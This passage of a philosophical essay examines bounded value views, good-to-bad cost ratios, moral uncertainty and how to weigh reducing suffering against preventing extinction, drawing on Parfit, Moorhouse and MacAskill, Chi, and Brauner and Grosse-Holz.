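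Suppose we value a population by multiplying its average well-being by an adjusted headcount of 20n/(n + 20) billion, where n is the actual headcount in billions. The adjusted headcount rises with n but never reaches 20 billion. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 count as 6.7 billion and are worth about 667 billion. A population with a well-being of 1 is always worth less than 20 billion, however large it is.

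But because this formula depends on average well-being, adding good lives can lower the total value. A hundred billion people with a well-being of 100 are worth about 1,667 billion. If we add another hundred billion with a well-being of 10, the average falls to 55 and the total value to 1,000 billion, although nobody is worse off. Hudson used such cases in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* to argue that Hurka's compromise is no improvement on simply averaging. Sider (1991) replied in *Might theory X be a theory of diminishing marginal value?* that some compromises avoid the objection.

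One way to escape it is to drop the average and let the total amount of good approach a limit. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) describes "Diminishing Value Views," on which each extra good life makes things better, but by less than the one before. He thinks these views face strong objections.

Few people would say the same about misery. If a billion people are being tortured, torturing a second billion seems to make things about twice as bad. The critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore mentions views on which only good lives have diminishing value, citing Hurka's paper and chapter 17 of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has compared the world to a beautiful painting with dirt on it. He would very much want to remove the dirt, but he suspects that making the painting larger would eventually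 stop adding much value.

### Subtracting the bad before or after the limit

On a bounded view, total value approaches a limit however many resources people use. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that bounded views differ in when we subtract the bad from the good. We can subtract first and then apply the limit to the result, or apply the limit to the good, work out the bad separately, and then subtract.

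Suppose that x units of resources used for good are worth 1,000x/(x + 1,000). The first unit adds almost exactly 1, the first 1,000 units add 500 between them, and no amount is worth as much as 1,000. Suppose also that a unit used for bad subtracts 1 before any limit applies, so the cost ratio starts at 1, and that people always use 40 units for good for every unit used for bad. The total then depends on the size of the civilization and on how we apply the limit:

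| Units used for bad | Units used for good | No limit | Subtract first, then apply the limit | Separate, equal limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | +39 | +37.5 | +37.5 | +37.5 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | +39,000 | +975 | +476 | −24 |
| 1,000,000 | 40,000,000 | +39,000,000 | +1,000 | +1 | −999,000 |

In the last column, once people use 1,000 units for bad, no amount used for good can make the total positive. Even a billion times as many units used for good would be worth less than 1,000.

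If we subtract bad from good before applying the limit, the limit never turns a positive total into a negative one, so we can still use the break-even condition to judge whether a known future is better than nothing. The condition can fail when we don't know which future we will get. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that good exceeds bad by a million units and a 0.1% chance that bad exceeds good by a million. Without a limit, the expected value is plus 998,000. If good has the same limit as before and bad has none, the likely future is worth 999 and the unlikely one minus a million, so the expected value is about minus 2.

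Moorhouse and MacAskill find subtracting first implausible for another reason. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people in our solar system, and suppose that it is nearly as good as a future can be. If a million galaxies of bad things exactly cancel several million galaxies of good ones, the total is zero. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then turn a future no better than extinction into one of the best possible.

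Separate limits avoid this result but make even a tiny proportion of bad very important. Suppose a common-sense utopia gets halfway to the limit on good, and the limit on bad is equally strict. A civilization that fills all 10²² stars within reach and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bad has a star system's worth of bad. This takes it halfway to the limit on bad, so it loses half the achievable value. The same fraction of the world's wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent.

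A limit on bad is also hard to defend, because in a world already close to that limit, adding any amount of agony would be worth it for a little more good. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that views with separate sums and no meaningful limit on bad are perhaps the least implausible bounded views. These are the views in the last column of the table, so an optimist who wants a bounded view has reason to worry about how large the future will be.

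She might prefer to set no limit on value. But if value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise is much better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find that at least as hard to accept.

### Lives too far away to affect

A limit on good also makes the value of what we do depend on people we can never affect. Suppose a planned settlement would use 100 units of resources for good and 1 for bad. If the limit applies only to good and nobody else exists in the universe, founding the settlement is worth about 91 − 1 = 90. But if galaxies we will never reach already contain a million units of good, the settlement's 100 units add only about 0.0001, so founding it is worth almost −1. It is strange that the decision should depend on how much good those galaxies contain, since the settlers' lives are the same in both cases.

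Moorhouse and MacAskill argue from the size of the universe that many bounded views hardly differ from unbounded ones in practice. If there are vast numbers of alien civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and a small enough stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight, so value would be nearly proportional to the resources we use. But this doesn't help an optimist whose limit applies only to good. In the settlement example, each unit of resources we use for good adds about a millionth while each unit used for bad subtracts 1, so the cost ratio is about a million for everything we do.

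She could instead limit only the value of the difference that humanity makes, and ignore everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that she can then prefer one plan to another that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. Suppose distant galaxies are worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances, and that humanity's contribution counts only up to 15. Plan A adds 10 either way, so the universe is worth 10 or 20. Plan B adds 21 if the galaxies are worth 0 and nothing if they are worth 10, so the universe is worth 21 or 10. Plan B gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, but its counted contribution is 15 or 0, which averages 7.5. Plan A's averages 10, so she would choose Plan A.

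### Choosing a common unit

Someone may also be unsure which theory of value is right. Suppose she thinks hedonism and a pluralism with expensive goods are equally likely, and that the cost ratio is 1 on the first and 1,000 on the second. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes "maximizing expected choiceworthiness" as the most influential proposal for such cases. This approach treats theories like possible states of the world. To evaluate an option, she multiplies its value according to each theory by her confidence in that theory, then adds the results.

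To do this she needs a common unit. If a unit of resources used for agony is equally bad on both theories, we can set D at 1. H is then 1 if hedonism is true and 0.001 if pluralism is, for an average of 0.5005. If the best use of resources is equally good on both, we can set H at 1, and D is either 1 or 1,000. A third option is to give both theories the same distance between the best and worst uses of a unit:

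| What is the same on both theories | Expected H | Expected D | Expected D / expected H | Is the total positive at a resource ratio of 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5005 | 1 | About 2 | Yes |
| H | 1 | 500.5 | About 500 | No |
| H + D | 0.2505 | 0.7495 | About 3 | Yes |

She has not changed her mind about any fact, or about how likely either theory is. The results differ because a theory by itself specifies only how its own values compare with one another. If we multiply all of pluralism's values by 1,000, its ranking of the options stays the same, but it has 1,000 times as much influence on the average. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which applies the method to artificial agents, compares this to measuring one theory in "utils" and the other in "micro-utils." At a resource ratio of 40, the expected total in our example is positive as long as agony is less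 than about 41 times as bad under pluralism as under hedonism.

There is a good case for using the same D here. The pluralist discounts simple pleasure, but she and the hedonist can agree about how bad an hour of burning is. It would be odd if the burning became 1,000 times worse because friendship turned out to matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill reason similarly when they compare ordinary utilitarianism with a strict negative version that counts only suffering, and think the two plausibly agree about the disvalue of bad things and disagree about the rest.

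Setting H equal also makes the value of bliss depend on how much energy it takes to produce. Suppose engineers discover how to make hedonium with half the energy. If hedonism is true, the best use of a joule is now twice as good. But if we keep H at 1 on both theories, an hour of bliss has to count for half as much as before. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a similar objection to comparing theories by the best and worst futures within reach. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under some of these methods, this discovery would have reduced the weight of unbounded theories by a factor of more than a billion.

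The case for using the same D is weaker when the high cost ratio comes from moral weight. Suppose the second theory is a suffering-focused view that gives pleasure the same weight as hedonism does, but gives pain 1,000 times the weight hedonism does. Someone who describes it this way will set H equal and get a ratio of 500. But we could also describe it as giving pain the same weight as hedonism does and pleasure a thousandth of the weight, which implies all the same choices but gives a ratio of 2.

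With a statistical method, we don't have to pick a description. We can list the possible futures, say how likely each is, and rescale the theories so that their values have the same standard deviation across those futures. If only two futures were possible, one using all resources for good and the other using them all for bad, the ratio would be about 3, as in the last row of the table. With more futures, the ratio depends on which ones we list and how likely we think they are.

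Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how much can depend on the method of comparing theories. They compare a safe option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction, with a riskier one that has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They divide their confidence equally among one unbounded theory and two bounded ones. On one of the bounded theories, the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. If the difference in value between the best future and extinction is the same on all three theories, the safe option is worth about 0.53 and the risky one about −333. Equalizing the variance makes the options nearly equal, while comparing the theories in pairs favors the risky one. They don't want to draw strong conclusions from this.

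Small amounts of confidence can also have large effects. With the same D, a 10% chance that hedonism is true keeps the ratio just below 10, even if pluralism is otherwise almost certain. With the same H, a 1% chance of the theory with a ratio of 1,000 raises the overall ratio to 11. If that theory's ratio were a million, the overall ratio would be about 10,000. This is the problem of fanaticism, in which a theory we have little confidence in determines the decision because it assigns such high stakes. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* proposes methods that avoid this by treating theories like members of a society whose interests must be combined. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* suggests that some theories may not be comparable, in which case we should average those that are and handle the rest another way.

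### Why uncertainty may favor reducing suffering

Chi argues that moral uncertainty gives us some reason to worry more about the worst futures. People rarely think the best happiness is good to a much greater degree than the worst suffering is bad. Most think the two are about equal, and those who are unsure usually wonder whether the suffering outweighs the happiness.

This argument has the advantage that its direction doesn't depend on the common unit. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to a cost ratio of 1 and a 40% chance to a ratio of 10. If D is the same on both theories, the overall ratio is about 1.6. If H is the same, it is 4.6. The overall ratio is above 1 for every choice of unit, as long as she gives some weight to ratios above 1 and none to ratios below it.

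But she may have reason to give weight to ratios below 1, because good could take fewer resources to produce than an equal amount of bad, as we saw with complex lives that are worth far more than agony is bad. MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord write in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that no reasonable view treats relieving suffering as less important than promoting happiness, but their claim is about moral weight, not resources. If she thinks ratios of 10 and one tenth are equally likely, the overall ratio is about 5 if H is the same in both cases and about 0.2 if D is. Whether it is above or below 1 then depends on the unit after all.

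River, the commenter who said that only expected happiness and suffering matter, also questioned whether people lean toward suffering, and suspected that those who do are unrepresentative. The survey by Caviola and colleagues gives some support to Chi, since respondents on average wanted considerably more happiness than suffering. But the survey didn't cover states as extreme as hedonium and dolorium.

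Chi adds that, since people agree more about what is bad than what is good, we might focus on reducing suffering when the most efficient way to increase happiness would mean less justice or diversity. This is a sensible way for people with different values to work together. It is weaker evidence about cost ratios, because people who agree that suffering is bad can still disagree about how much happiness would make up for it.

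### Preferences nobody has yet

Chi's last argument is for people who think what matters is whether preferences are satisfied. Chi finds it bizarre to create people who crave green cubes just to give them green cubes, as Tomasik does with his beings who want paper clips. But creating such people and then giving them no cubes does seem bad. Both judgments fit antifrustrationism, the view that frustrated preferences are bad and the satisfied preferences of people we create are neutral.

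On this view, creating new people can add disvalue but no value, so there is no finite cost ratio for a future made up of them. Extinction still matters, because it would frustrate the preferences of people alive today. Most of them want to go on living, and many want their children and grandchildren to have good lives. But there are only about eight billion of us, and a civilization that spread through the galaxy could contain vastly more people, each with preferences that might go unsatisfied.

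A commenter on Chi's post extends the argument to people who already exist. Suppose someone could reprogram you to care far more about a green cube than you now care about your family, and then give you the cube. If new satisfactions can outweigh old frustrations, you would be better off, and you would be grateful afterward. Most of us would still consider this a terrible thing to happen to us. If creating and satisfying a new preference doesn't compensate you, it is less obvious that doing so for someone new improves the world.

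But there are other ways to explain what is wrong with the green cubes. We could say that satisfying a preference is good only if the person enjoys it or the thing she wants is worth having. A child who grows up loving music and spends her life playing it would then be a good addition to the world, even though she had no preferences before she was born. Chi thinks this is the least certain of the three arguments and that there are many possible ways around it.

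### Survival or avoiding the worst

Chi's arguments support giving s-risks more weight, but they don't imply that anyone should work only on s-risks. Chi says that none of the arguments settles what to focus on, since that also depends on how likely the worst futures are and how much we can do about them.

Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 95% chance of a future that uses 100 units of resources for good and a 5% chance of one that uses 100 for bad. Value is proportional to resources, H is 1, and extinction counts as zero. We can then compare raising the chance of survival by one percentage point with turning one percentage point's chance of the bad future into a neutral one:

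| Cost ratio | Expected value if humanity survives | Value of one more point of survival | Value of one less point of the bad future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +90 | +0.9 | +1 |
| 10 | +45 | +0.45 | +10 |
| 19 | 0 | 0 | +19 |
| 100 | −405 | −4.05 | +100 |

At a cost ratio of 1, the two kinds of work are about equally valuable per point. At a ratio of 10, preventing the bad future is about 22 times as valuable per point, so someone should still work on survival if a point of survival is more than 22 times as easy to achieve. It could well be, because we know how to watch for asteroids and contain epidemics, but it is much harder to know what would prevent astronomical suffering centuries from now.

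The critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz concludes that preventing extinction is less valuable than many longtermists believe, and that reducing s-risks and improving the quality of the future are more promising. But the critic concedes that complex value counts against other longtermist work too. If friendship and achievement take enormous resources to produce, persuading future people to pursue them will also add less value.

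The critic firmly rejects making extinction more likely, although the last row of the table might seem to imply that we should. Even people who think extinction would be good in principle should not try to cause it, the critic argues, because trying would discredit efforts to reduce suffering, betray people with other values, and perhaps cause catastrophes that left survivors in a worse world. The zero in the example also leaves out the deaths of everyone alive. Nobody should take such drastic action based on a cost ratio that could be 2 or 500 depending on the unit chosen.

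Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend extinction prevention by arguing that if humans die out, other beings might settle the same region of space and treat its inhabitants worse. They guess that the chance of such settlement is 30%. On that guess, someone who expects human settlement to be bad overall should still want humans to survive if settlement by the others would be more than about 3.3 times as bad (1/0.3). The critic doubts that we have evidence for such a difference. Humans have extended concern to strangers and to some animals, but they have also built factory farms. The other beings might also take millions or billions of years to evolve, and would then reach less of the universe.

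Another reply is that survival keeps our options open. If people later discover that spreading through space would do more harm than good, they can decide against it, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that future people would need a lot of knowledge, kindness and coordination to hold back. A civilization with only a little more of each than ours would probably settle space anyway, so the option to hold back is worth least in the futures where settling space would do the most harm.

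Brauner and Grosse-Holz also point out that work against extinction often prevents smaller catastrophes and encourages countries to cooperate. A war that killed half of humanity might leave the survivors crueler and more suspicious, so preventing it could also reduce s-risks. The critic accepts that cooperation is valuable but thinks people who want more of it should promote it directly.

Ord appeals to a partnership between generations. Our ancestors handed down knowledge and institutions, and we would destroy that legacy if we let it end with us. This argument doesn't depend on any cost ratio, so it may persuade people who distrust such calculations. The critic answers that an inherited project can be too harmful to continue, and that we may owe more to the victims of past atrocities than to those who wanted the project to go on.

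MacAskill currently suspects that work to make good futures better is generally more important than work to reduce s-risks, though he is far from certain. In draft work that Forethought mentions, he estimates that under moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. But he expects people to create bads less often than they miss opportunities to create goods, and he notes that many people who work on s-risks have come to feel clueless about how to reduce them.

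His reasons don't favor preventing extinction over improving the future. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future would then be worth 10% of the best possible one. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best possible value, while making every surviving future ideal would add 80% of 90%, or 72%. If a high cost ratio reduced the expected value of survival from 10% to 1%, those figures would be 0.2% and 79.2%. Improving the future would then have almost 400 times as much potential as preventing extinction, rather than 36 times, although nobody could realize more than a fraction of that potential.

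Defenders of extinction prevention can reply that if the future's value depends on many things going right together, most attempts to improve it would achieve very little. Raising a future from a ten-billionth to a billionth of the best possible value multiplies its value by ten, but the gain is tiny compared with saving a civilization that would have come close to the best. If they are right, the futures most worth protecting are those in which people would eventually get most things right without our help.

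The two kinds of work can also make each other more valuable. In the example with a 5% chance of the bad future, survival is worth nothing at a cost ratio of 19. If people halved that chance to 2.5%, raising the chance of the good future to 97.5%, survival would be worth 97.5 − 47.5 = 50, and each percentage point of survival would add 0.5.
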